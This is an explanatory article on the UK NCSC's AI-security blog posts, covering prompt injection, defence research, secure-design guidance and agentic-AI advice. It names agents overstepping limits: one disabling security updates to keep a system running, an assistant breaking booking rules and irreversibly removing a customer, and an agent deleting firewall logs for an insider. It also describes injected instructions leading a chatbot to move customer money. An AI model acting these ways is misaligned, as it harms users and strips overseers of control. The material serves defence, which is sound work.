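# The UK National Cyber Security Centre's blog on AI security

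## What the blog is and how much weight a post carries

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British government's adviser on cyber security and part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The NCSC says on its home page that its purpose is to help businesses, the public sector and individuals protect the online services and devices they depend on. Its staff also write a blog, and since 2022 some of the posts have dealt with artificial intelligence. These posts discuss how to build AI systems that attackers cannot easily turn against their owners and, more recently, what to do about attackers who use AI.

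Two other government bodies are relevant to these posts. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, does similar work to the NCSC and joined it in issuing the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development in November 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests advanced AI models. It studied more than 30 of the most capable systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

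The NCSC cannot make anyone follow its advice. Its slide presentation *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* describes the agency as the UK's national technical authority on cyber security and as part of the government, "but not a policy department or a regulator". Advice in a blog post becomes an obligation only if someone with the power to require it does so, such as a regulator or a customer who writes it into a contract. The government can also give a post more influence. In 2026 it sent business leaders an open letter about AI and cyber attacks, which only made recommendations, and techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* pointed readers to two NCSC posts alongside the letter.

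### Terms the posts rely on

Most of the posts concern large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *ChatGPT and large language models*, a March 2023 post by David C and Paul J, describes an LLM as an algorithm trained on a large amount of text, typically scraped from the open internet. Training turns the relationships between words into a probability model that can estimate how a text is likely to continue. The model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text "The capital of France is", the model assigns "Paris" a high probability and most other tokens a very low one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this step hundreds of times to produce a long answer.

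The prompt is the text the model starts from. In everyday use the word means the question a person types, but in a product built on an LLM the prompt usually also includes the developer's instructions and any documents the software has fetched, such as an email or a web page. The model receives all of this as a single run of tokens, so a sentence planted in an email can work like an instruction from the developer. This problem is known as prompt injection.

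In 2023, David C and Paul J addressed readers' fear that a chatbot would learn their secrets and repeat them to strangers. They explained that sending a prompt does not in itself change the model. They considered it more realistic to worry that the company running the chatbot could see and store every query, and might use those queries to develop later versions.

An AI agent is a system in which a model takes actions as well as writing text. Ordinary software gives the model a set of tools, such as a web browser or a network scanner. The model's output specifies which tool to use and what to do with it. The software runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt, and this repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. The 2026 posts often use the word "agentic" to describe this arrangement.

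### How to read a post

A typical post shows its author, the author's job title, the date and the intended readers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, dated 8 December 2025, is by David C, "Technical Director for Platforms Research", and is meant for cyber security professionals. He writes partly in the first person. He mentions a misunderstanding he has noticed in conversations with other security professionals, and he introduces his central claim, that LLMs are "inherently confusable", with "I'd argue". The post is a senior technical official's considered view, published on the agency's own website, so it carries more weight than a private opinion but much less than a ruling by the NCSC.

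A post can contain both its authors' own views and advice from the NCSC. In March 2023, David C and Paul J mostly explained and speculated, but they used the words "the NCSC recommends" to introduce two pieces of advice: not to include sensitive information in queries to public LLMs, and not to submit queries that would cause trouble if they became public. A reader can reasonably give this advice more weight than the surrounding paragraphs because the authors give it on the NCSC's behalf.

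Many authors on the blog sign with a first name and an initial, while others give a full name, as Peter Haigh did on 1 December 2026. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, also signs in full. He may be the David C who signs other posts, but the matching name and initial don't prove it, and David C's posts give a different job title. New Zealand also has an agency called the NCSC, whose *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* offers separate advice on the same subject.

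The writers' job titles suggest what kind of evidence a post rests on. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Chismon wrote the post of 24 November 2026 with an incident handler and a lead data scientist. The post's main factual claim, that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, rests on what the NCSC has observed and on incidents that organisations have reported. Outsiders cannot inspect those incidents, though an agency that responds to serious attacks is well placed to notice a change. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises Chismon's post of 21 September as an argument from the nature of attack and defence, in which attackers get a clear signal when they succeed and defenders mostly do not. Anyone who knows the field can dispute that argument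 without access to secret information.

A post's date matters more than it would on most government websites. In March 2023 David C and Paul J told organisations that running an LLM on their own machines was "likely to be highly expensive". By November 2026, according to Martin, the NCSC was listing "cheap, capable open models" among the reasons for attackers' falling costs. The blog's writers knew their advice might not last. In August 2023, in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C compared the state of knowledge about LLMs to software "in beta", meaning released for testing before it is finished.

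### Guidance, assessments and standards

The NCSC also publishes formal guidance, intelligence assessments and contributions to technical standards, and press coverage does not always distinguish these from the blog. The NCSC website labels Haigh's page of 1 December "Blog Post" and the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published a few weeks earlier, "Report". Some texts are harder to classify. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* describes a 2026 text as guidance, but the text is signed by one official, Ruth C, head of the vulnerability management group, which is more typical of the blog.

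Formal guidance represents the institution's position. *Guidelines for secure AI system development* lists the NCSC, CISA and 21 other agencies as its publishers, including the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada and France. Getting that many governments to agree on a text takes longer than writing a post, and probably makes the result more cautious. On the day of publication, the NCSC promised in a press release, *UK develops new global guidelines AI security*, a blog post by officials who had worked on the document. That post introduces the Guidelines to developers, but the agencies' joint advice is in the Guidelines themselves.

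The NCSC also reuses material from the blog in its guidance. *AI and cyber security*, its introduction for general readers, links to the March 2023 post and repeats almost word for word the post's remark that nobody can filter all the "controversial" material out of an LLM's training data. A post can therefore be an early version of what the agency later says in its own name, although a reader in 2023 could not have known which parts the agency would repeat.

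A separate team, NCSC Assessment, writes intelligence assessments, which forecast threats. The team combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, so readers cannot check all of the evidence. But the assessments use the "probability yardstick" shared by British intelligence analysts, in which each phrase stands for a fixed range of likelihood. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, describes fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks as "unlikely" by 2027, which means roughly a 25 to 35 per cent chance. A company would plan for a one-in-four risk of a serious attack, although "unlikely" in ordinary English might suggest a risk it could safely ignore.

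Some of the forecasts also come with conditions. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming defences lagged behind or stayed as they were. The forecast would not have been wrong if defences had improved sharply and the systems had withstood attacks.

Blog posts have no such scale. When David C writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection, he gives no number for the phrase. Confusingly, blog posts can use the same expressions as the yardstick. The March 2023 post says that LLM providers will "almost certainly" use stored queries to develop their services, which sounds like a term from the yardstick, but the post doesn't mention it.

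A technical standard, which sets out requirements that an organisation can check its systems against, goes through the most review. The relevant standard here is TS 104 223, from the European standards body ETSI, and the NCSC traces its history to the 2023 Guidelines. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed a code of practice and consulted on a draft, holding 12 workshops and receiving 123 written responses. Of the respondents, 80% supported the approach and 11% opposed it, and the main complaint was that they wanted more help putting the code into practice. An implementation guide was added, and specialists at ETSI then reviewed the material again before approving it as a technical specification. The specification is still voluntary, though the NCSC's slides mention plans to upgrade it to a full European standard in line with the EU's AI Act, which would bring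 it much closer to the law. In his December 2025 post, David C arranges his advice to match TS 104 223, so readers can see which of his suggestions are backed by a more formal document.

### The main posts on AI

- **31 August 2022:** The NCSC's *Introducing our new machine learning security principles* (2022) presents a set of formal principles.
- **14 March 2023:** David C and Paul J on the risks of ChatGPT and other LLMs.
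- **30 August 2023:** David C on the dangers of building products on LLMs.
- **30 August 2023:** Martin R, in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, on why established security practice still applies to machine learning.
- **27 November 2023:** Claire W, in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, on the 2023 Guidelines.
- **8 December 2025:** David C on prompt injection.
- **Spring 2026:** a post written with AISI on using AI for defence, which AISI announced in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.
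- **2026:** two posts that techUK mentions, one on why defenders need to be ready for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), the other by Jonathan Ellison, the NCSC's director of national resilience.
- **2026:** Ruth C on using AI to find software vulnerabilities, if this counts as a post.
- **21 September 2026:** David Chismon, *One does not simply defend agentically*.
- **October 2026:** Paul J and Brad A on a new AI chapter in the NCSC's list of research problems.
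- **24 November 2026:** David Chismon, Kris B and Ellen T on defending against agentic attacks.
- **1 December 2026:** Peter Haigh, in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

The post that techUK describes as about readiness for frontier AI may be the one AISI announced, in which case the list counts it twice. The 2022 blog post is easy to confuse with the formal guidance it introduces, *Principles for the security of machine learning*. The guidance has August 2022 on its cover, and the NCSC revised it in May 2024.

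The list has no posts between November 2023 and December 2025. During those two years, the NCSC's work on AI appeared mostly in the revised principles, the ETSI standard and two intelligence assessments instead.

The subject of the posts has also shifted. In 2022 they were about protecting AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* quotes Kate S, the NCSC's data science research lead, explaining that software security depends on understanding how a component works, which is hard with machine learning. The two posts from August 2023 and the one from December 2025 are also about protecting AI. Most of the 2026 posts are about how attackers or defenders can use AI. The latest, by Haigh, responds to an AISI test in which two models solved its hardest hacking exercise, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports.

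The NCSC had written about the newer subject before. In March 2023, David C and Paul J gave a section of their post to whether LLMs make life easier for criminals. They expected more convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and saw only a "low risk" that an unskilled attacker would produce highly capable malware. *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, an NCSC assessment, covered the subject in January 2024. A Paul J also signed the October 2026 post, which opens with the statement that the latest models are "re-writing what is possible for both cyber attackers and defenders".

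## Limiting the harm of prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text that makes the application act against its developer's intent. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the application and plants the text in something it will process later, such as an email or a web page. The user is then often the victim. David C's December 2025 post gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction.

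Microsoft (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI security flaws people report to it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that, even without an attacker, a model can accidentally act on instructions written for human readers.

### Why David C rejects the comparison with SQL injection

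Prompt injection reminds many security professionals of SQL injection, a much older flaw in websites. SQL is a language that software uses to send commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up an order by surname, and builds the command by pasting whatever the customer typed into a line of SQL. An attacker who types SQL instead of a surname may get the whole customer database, because the database runs the entire line, including what the attacker typed.

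A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The developer sends the command first, with a gap where the surname belongs, and the database parses it. The surname arrives separately and can only fill the gap. If it contains SQL, the database searches for a customer whose surname matches that text. This works for every input, so the developer doesn't have to guess what attackers will type.

David C argues that an LLM has no equivalent separation between instructions and data, because it receives the instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens and only predicts the next one. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to give priority to instructions, but he sees these as attempts to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it.

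David C therefore prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The candidate, who can't put people forward for interview, gets the recruitment tool to do it. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks an LLM will stay confusable. A developer who accepts this will spend less time cleaning the input and more time limiting what the LLM has the power to do.

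In August 2023, David C wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology". His example was a bank chatbot that answers customers' questions and carries out their instructions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction with an injection hidden in the reference. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the model reads the transactions and follows the hidden instruction to send the customer's money to the attacker. He advised organisations to build such a system only if they would be happy with the worst outcome its permissions allow. By 2025 he could explain why the flaw might be permanent and point to research on limiting the damage, but his core advice had barely changed.

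### Whether a missing boundary rules out an adequate defence

The next-token argument alone doesn't show that a model with "no built-in boundary" has "no reliable defence". LLMs learned to tell French from English well, though nobody built that distinction into them, and a model could likewise learn to ignore instructions in a CV nearly all the time. But training cannot give the guarantee that a parameterised query gives, because developers can only measure how a model responds to the attacks they try, and attackers can look for others.

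A system can also limit what a weak model inside it can do, as David C accepts. He writes that the risk "can't be mitigated", but he seems to mean that nobody can remove it, since he then explains how to reduce it.

The research he cites on marking untrusted text shows how hard it is to judge a defence from its test results. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft put a special character between all the words of a document and told the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. They tested this on 1,000 documents containing injections, using OpenAI models from 2023. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised documents, the marking cut the share of successful attacks from about 50% to about 3%. Encoding the whole document cut it to zero, but made the model much worse at its ordinary work. The attacks were simple variations on getting the model to reply with a single keyword.

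Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but in most cases the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time. Against marking, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The researchers gave their attackers large computing budgets and tested each defence on its own, so the result shows that these defences can fail but is only weak evidence of what resources a criminal would need to beat several together. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences which work on one set of tests often fail on another.

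*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This supports David C's preference for safeguards outside the model, although the task suited such a safeguard, because code can search a reply for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise a payment the customer didn't want.

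### How often attacks succeed against 2026 models

Newer models resist far more of the attacks in their developers' tests than older ones do. The figures below come from two VentureBeat articles, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). The tests differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Reported by |
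|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
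| Claude Opus 5 | General test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% | Cross |

The Decoder's headline is more hopeful than David C's post, at least about browsers. But the 129 scenarios were not a random sample of what attackers do, since a real attacker picks whatever works. Even if they had been, a score of zero would be compatible with up to about 2.3% of scenarios being vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level.

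*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a successful attack. The researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of attempts in a small sample. David C thanks Rehberger in the December 2025 post for discussing it with him.

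The developers don't consider the problem solved either. OpenAI conceded in December 2025, the month of the NCSC post, that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score too well on the commonly used robustness tests for the tests to reveal much. The company has trained an automated attacker to find the remaining flaws before release. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has an interest in such findings.

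A low failure rate can still be too high, because attackers can try many times. Suppose the bank's chatbot obeys one hostile message in 1,000. If an attacker sends 1,000 independent messages, the chance that it resists them all is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Hiding each message in a one-penny payment would cost the attacker £10 in total. At GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate, 24 messages would give the attacker a better than even chance of at least one success.

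Real attempts are not independent, however. If they were, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but reaching that rate in the test took 200 attempts. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the effect of repeated attempts, but it can also understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure.

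### Designs that limit what a fooled model can do

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to enforce this rule, all of which make the agent less flexible, and apply them to ten example applications.

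The strictest design is the action selector. The model turns a user's request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the results, so injected text in them can't affect it. However, the developer has to foresee every useful action. In "plan then execute", the model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks for today's schedule to go to their boss, text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a second email to the plan, but it can still change what the one email says.

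Two other patterns separate reading from acting. In the "dual LLM" pattern, one model has tools but never sees untrusted text, while a second reads the text and has no tools. Ordinary software carries values between them, so the first model can have an email sent to an address it has not seen. In the "map-reduce" pattern, a separate model reads each document and may return only a very limited answer, such as yes or no. Instructions hidden in an invoice can then cause that invoice to be misfiled, but they can't affect how the system treats other invoices.

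CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, takes the separation further. David C cites it as one of the first major publications in this area. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues classify it as "code then execute", in which the model writes a short program for the task, and the program calls the tools and passes untrusted text to models without privileges. The program is fixed before the text arrives, but the text can still change the content of an email the program sends.

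The sixth pattern, context minimisation, deals with hostile users. The software deletes the user's original words before the model writes its reply, so a customer who asks for a car quote can't also talk the chatbot into a discount.

### The steps in order

David C's advice can be summarised in six steps, listed below in the order a development team would need them. The drawbacks and warning signs included are partly inferred from the research.

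1. Decide whether an LLM is suitable. If the system can't tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution, David C says it may not be a good use for one. The cost is a product or feature the organisation has to give up. A team has probably skipped this step if nobody can name the worst outcome or the person who accepted it.

2. Assume that an attacker can turn the model. David C puts the possible harm at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Developers and managers need time and training to think this way. A design whose main protection is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore malicious instructions fails at this step.

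3. Cut the model's privileges to those of the least trusted source it reads. David C takes this rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that reads email from strangers should have no tool that the organisation would refuse to a stranger. Users lose convenience, because the assistant that reads a complaint can't also issue the refund. The step has failed if the records show a privileged action soon after the model read outside text.

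4. Add deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that always enforces the same limit. Besides the designs above, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions Microsoft's FIDES, which tracks where information came from and controls where it may go. These safeguards take engineering work and block some legitimate requests. A team can test them by replacing the model's output with the worst output it can think of and checking whether the code stops the action.

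5. Make attacks harder, for instance by marking untrusted text or using a model trained to resist. This is fairly cheap, though detectors raise false alarms. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. A defence that passes fixed tests and fails against an attacker who adapts is giving false comfort.

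6. Log and monitor. David C suggests recording tool use and possibly everything the model reads and writes. He expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls may give early warning. The logs cost money to store and will contain private data, and someone has to read the alerts. If a test attack produces no alert, the monitoring doesn't work. An attacker who can practise on an account of their own may give no warning to the victim.

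Asking the user to approve each action is a common extra safeguard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive user can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters.

### The bank assistant under two designs

In a weak design, the bank gives one model the customer's transactions, the chat and a tool for making payments. The bank uses the prompt to instruct the model never to obey instructions in a transaction reference. When the customer asks about this month's spending, the model reads the malicious reference. If it follows the instructions there, it calls the payment tool, and the bank's software makes the payment because the request comes from a logged-in customer's session. Only the model's tendency to ignore the text protects the money, and the bank may not learn of the failure until the customer complains.

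A stronger design would use code to answer most of the question. The software adds up the amounts for each month without a model reading the references. If the customer wants spending by category, a model without tools reads one reference at a time and returns a category from a fixed list, and the software rejects any other answer. The malicious reference can at worst cause its own transaction to be miscategorised, so the customer might see a penny under "travel" that belongs under "gifts".

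Payments would go through a separate session that contains only what the customer typed. The model fills in the recipient and the amount. Ordinary code then checks them against the customer's saved recipients and a spending limit, and the customer must approve the payment on the banking app's usual screen. The bank logs rejected categories and blocked payments, and a cluster of them would suggest that someone is sending injections.

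The stronger design limits what customers can ask the LLM to do. For example, a customer can't ask it to read a friend's payment reference and pay whatever the friend says the customer owes, because that would let outside text determine a payment. The bank could allow such requests with the customer's approval, but the protection would then depend on the customer reading the screen properly. In 2023 David C suggested the simpler option of treating an LLM like any product still in testing and perhaps not letting it make transactions for customers at all.

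### Whether the predicted wave of breaches has come

David C ends the December 2025 post with a warning based on the history of SQL injection. By his account, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected. A decade of leaks then led to better habits, and SQL injection is now "rarely seen in websites". He fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build LLMs into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

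David C's claim that SQL injection is rare is doubtful. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, ranks it second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. MITRE based the list on 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). The ranking combines how often a weakness appears in disclosed vulnerabilities with how severe it is, as Appknox's *CWE Top 25* explains, so it doesn't measure the share of websites affected. David C could be right about well-maintained websites. But developers evidently still release software with this flaw, even though it has had a complete cure for many years. That makes his warning about prompt injection, which has no complete cure, more worrying.

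The best-known case of indirect prompt injection from 2025 is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. According to Glasp's *Indirect Prompt Injection*, the security firm Aim Labs showed that Copilot could leak a company's internal data after a user merely received an email. EchoLeak and Rehberger's 2026 attack on Claude Code were demonstrations by researchers, not criminal breaches, but both showed that widely used products had serious flaws.

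Cross cites an IBM estimate that the average breach from prompt injection costs $5.89 million. If the estimate rests on actual cases, some organisations have already suffered such breaches, but we can't tell how many from an average. This evidence doesn't establish that the wave of breaches has arrived, nor does it rule out breaches that victims have missed or kept quiet. David C gave no date for the wave. SQL injection peaked at least ten years after it was first described in the 1990s. On that timetable, prompt injection, named in 2022, would peak in the 2030s.

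## Securing an AI system from design to operation

Besides prompt injection, attackers can tamper with a model's training data, hide malicious code in a model file, or break into the server by the usual means. The 2023 Guidelines cover all of these threats, from the decision to use AI to the daily running of the system.

### Who the Guidelines are for

The NCSC led work on the guidelines. According to its press release of 27 November 2023, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. Seventeen companies and research groups also contributed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

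The NCSC and CISA wrote mainly for "providers", meaning people or organisations that develop an AI system, or have someone else develop it, and then sell it or put it into use under their own name. Many providers rent their model from another company through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over a network. A recruitment firm that builds a CV-screening tool on a rented model is therefore a provider, even if it has never trained a model.

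The agencies give providers most of the responsibility because users rarely know enough about a system to judge its risks. If a provider can't remove a risk, it should tell its customers about it and explain how to use the product safely. The advice applies to all machine learning, so it covers a bank's fraud detector as well as a chatbot. It deals only with security and leaves out tests for safety and fairness.

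### What a provider does at each stage

The 17 guidelines cover four stages. Each describes what a well-run provider does, but the agencies don't list the evidence a provider should be able to show. The evidence suggested below is inferred from the guidelines' wording, with the recruitment firm as the example.

In **secure design**, the provider decides whether the task needs AI. If it does, the provider chooses between training a model, adapting an existing one and renting one, and checks the security of any outside supplier. The agencies note that a simpler model can be easier to interpret than a large one. The provider also works out what would happen if the model failed or an attacker took control of it (threat modelling), and restricts the actions the model can trigger. The recruitment firm might let the model score a CV but not send an interview invitation. A reviewer should ask for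 the threat model and a record of the options the firm rejected, because a firm that can't name an alternative to an LLM probably didn't consider one.

**Secure development** mostly means knowing what is in the system. The provider holds suppliers of models and data to the same standards as its other suppliers, and has a replacement ready for anything critical. It tracks its models, data, prompts and logs, and can restore an earlier version after an attack. It documents where the training data came from and what the system is not meant to do. It also manages "technical debt", the future cost of shortcuts, which the agencies expect to be high in AI because developers work fast. The recruitment firm should have an inventory showing the source and version of each component. A reviewer could also ask staff to demonstrate restoring last month's version, since an inventory doesn't show that the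 backups work.

Before **secure deployment**, the provider tests the system's security, for instance by red teaming, in which people attack the system to find flaws. It controls access to the model and its data, and watches for customers who send large numbers of queries to copy the model. It prepares for incidents and keeps offline backups. The safest settings should be the default, and customers should get good audit logs at no extra charge. The most useful evidence is the test report, including the flaws the testers found and what the provider did about them, because a report that lists no flaws may only reflect weak testing.

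**Secure operation and maintenance** begins once people are using the system. The provider logs inputs, as far as privacy law allows, and looks for sudden and gradual changes in the model's behaviour. It treats a major change to the data, model or prompt like a new version of the product. The recruitment firm's supplier may replace the rented model, and a tool that was safe may then behave differently. A reviewer should therefore ask for test results from before and after the last change of model. The firm should also be able to show how an outside researcher can report a flaw, and what happened to the last report.

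### The Guidelines' links to the blog and the older principles

In the blog post introducing the Guidelines, Claire W writes that the NCSC and CISA "commit to regularly reviewing these guidelines". No revised edition seems to have appeared by December 2026. The NCSC has published its newer advice separately, so a provider who reads only the 2023 text will find little about AI agents beyond the instruction to restrict what an AI component can do.

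The Guidelines also draw partly on the NCSC's machine-learning principles of August 2022. The agencies say they stayed close to two general frameworks for secure software, one from the NCSC and one from the US standards agency NIST. They refer to the principles for technical detail, particularly on how the choice of model affects security. The principles come first in the list of further reading, with a link to the 2022 blog post that introduced them.

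### Ordinary failures, and the guidelines that apply

In August 2023, three months before the Guidelines, Martin R described several recent security problems in machine learning. He argued that established security practice could have reduced the harm from many of them.

| Problem | What went wrong | Guideline that applies | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe model files | Pickle, a common Python tool for saving models, can run hidden code when someone loads a file | Design: treat outside models as untrusted code | Use a safer format, or scan the file and load it in isolation |
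| MLflow, March 2023 | A flaw in this project-management tool let a remote attacker read any file on the server | Development: maintain well-secured components | Know which version is running and install the fix |
| PyTorch, December 2022 | An attacker put a malicious package on a public site under the name of a real PyTorch component | Development: secure the supply chain | Specify where each package comes from and check its hash |
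| Data poisoning | An attacker alters the data a model learns from | Design: check the data. Development: document its sources | Test the model's behaviour and limit its powers |

The guideline on model files matches its example most closely. The agencies warn that a third-party model "could enable remote code execution", which is the problem Martin R describes with Pickle. He recommends scanning the files but warns that a scanner may miss the most sophisticated attacks. He considers trusted sources and known hashes more important. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

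MLflow's developers fixed the flaw quickly, but users who hadn't installed the fix remained exposed. Those users needed the guideline on development, because the one on updates is addressed to the people who make software. They could also have limited who could reach the server.

The PyTorch attack could have succeeded against a fairly careful team. The agencies advise getting components from "verified" developers, and PyTorch's developers were reputable. But users' software normally gave the public site priority over PyTorch's own repository, so it fetched the fake package. Only a check on the individual package would have stopped this.

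None of the guidelines would have been certain to catch the data poisoning attack. Martin R cites research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker can poison a very large model with access to only a tiny part of its training data. Checking a dataset's hash can prove that the data hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but someone may have poisoned it before then. The recruitment firm can't inspect its supplier's training data, but it can test the model and, as Martin R suggests, add fixed rules that block damaging actions.

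### Whether the Guidelines only restate old advice

Critics made this complaint from the start. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) calls the Guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" and the "barest of outlines", although the reviewer also found them a useful basis for a company's own security playbook.

Martin R had already given the best reply. He imagines a reader objecting that everyone does these things already, and answers with the cases above. They show that teams using some of the most popular machine learning tools were exposed to attacks that security staff had long known how to prevent. Because he chose the cases to make his point, we can't use them to estimate what share of AI incidents come from neglecting the basics.

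Some of the advice in the Guidelines is too vague, even if it is correct. The Guidelines say providers should apply "appropriate checks" to data, "appropriate controls" to what they send to outside services and "appropriate restrictions" to a model's actions, but leave providers to decide what is appropriate. Two firms could do very different amounts of work and both say they had followed the Guidelines. Respondents to the government's consultation on its later code of practice made a similar complaint.

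### From the Guidelines to a European standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the final code and an implementation guide in January 2025. Both are voluntary, as HackerOne's *Aligning Global Standards* notes. HackerOne, which helps companies work with outside security researchers, took part in the consultation.

The code has 13 principles. It adds a fifth stage, the end of a system's life, when the owner has to dispose of the model and its data safely. The 2023 Guidelines mention decommissioning only briefly, under technical debt. The code also has a separate principle on human responsibility for AI systems. The implementation guide is probably the more useful addition, because it links detailed actions to examples of how organisations use AI. According to the NCSC's slides, John Sotiropoulos of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security,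 led work on the guide.

Under the 2023 Guidelines, providers of AI models and components should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. But the code doesn't directly cover companies that only sell models or components and play no part in deploying them, according to HackerOne's *The UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. A firm that buys a model from one of these companies may therefore need to write its security requirements into the contract.

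ETSI's specification TS 104 223 keeps the code's 13 principles and has since become a full European standard, EN 304 223, as planned. In a May 2026 blog post, the NCSC names EN 304 223 as the source of baseline security requirements for AI systems, including agents. The upgrade gives the requirements more formal standing, but they are still voluntary.

### Guidance on AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies, including the NCSC and CISA, in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It keeps nearly the same four stages as the 2023 Guidelines. The agencies' main advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access.

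Much of what is new concerns identity and permissions. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, so the organisation can tell which agent did what and refuse any agent it doesn't recognise. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an agent installs software updates and can change files anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend that agents be unable to change logs, and that any request to delete them need a person's approval.

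An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running for as long as possible and turns off security updates because they require a restart. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, describes a real case that followed in August 2026, in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

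The NCSC summarised the joint guidance in a blog post on 15 May, *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), which New Business reprinted. The post is shorter than the guidance and puts more emphasis on people. Before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should know who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

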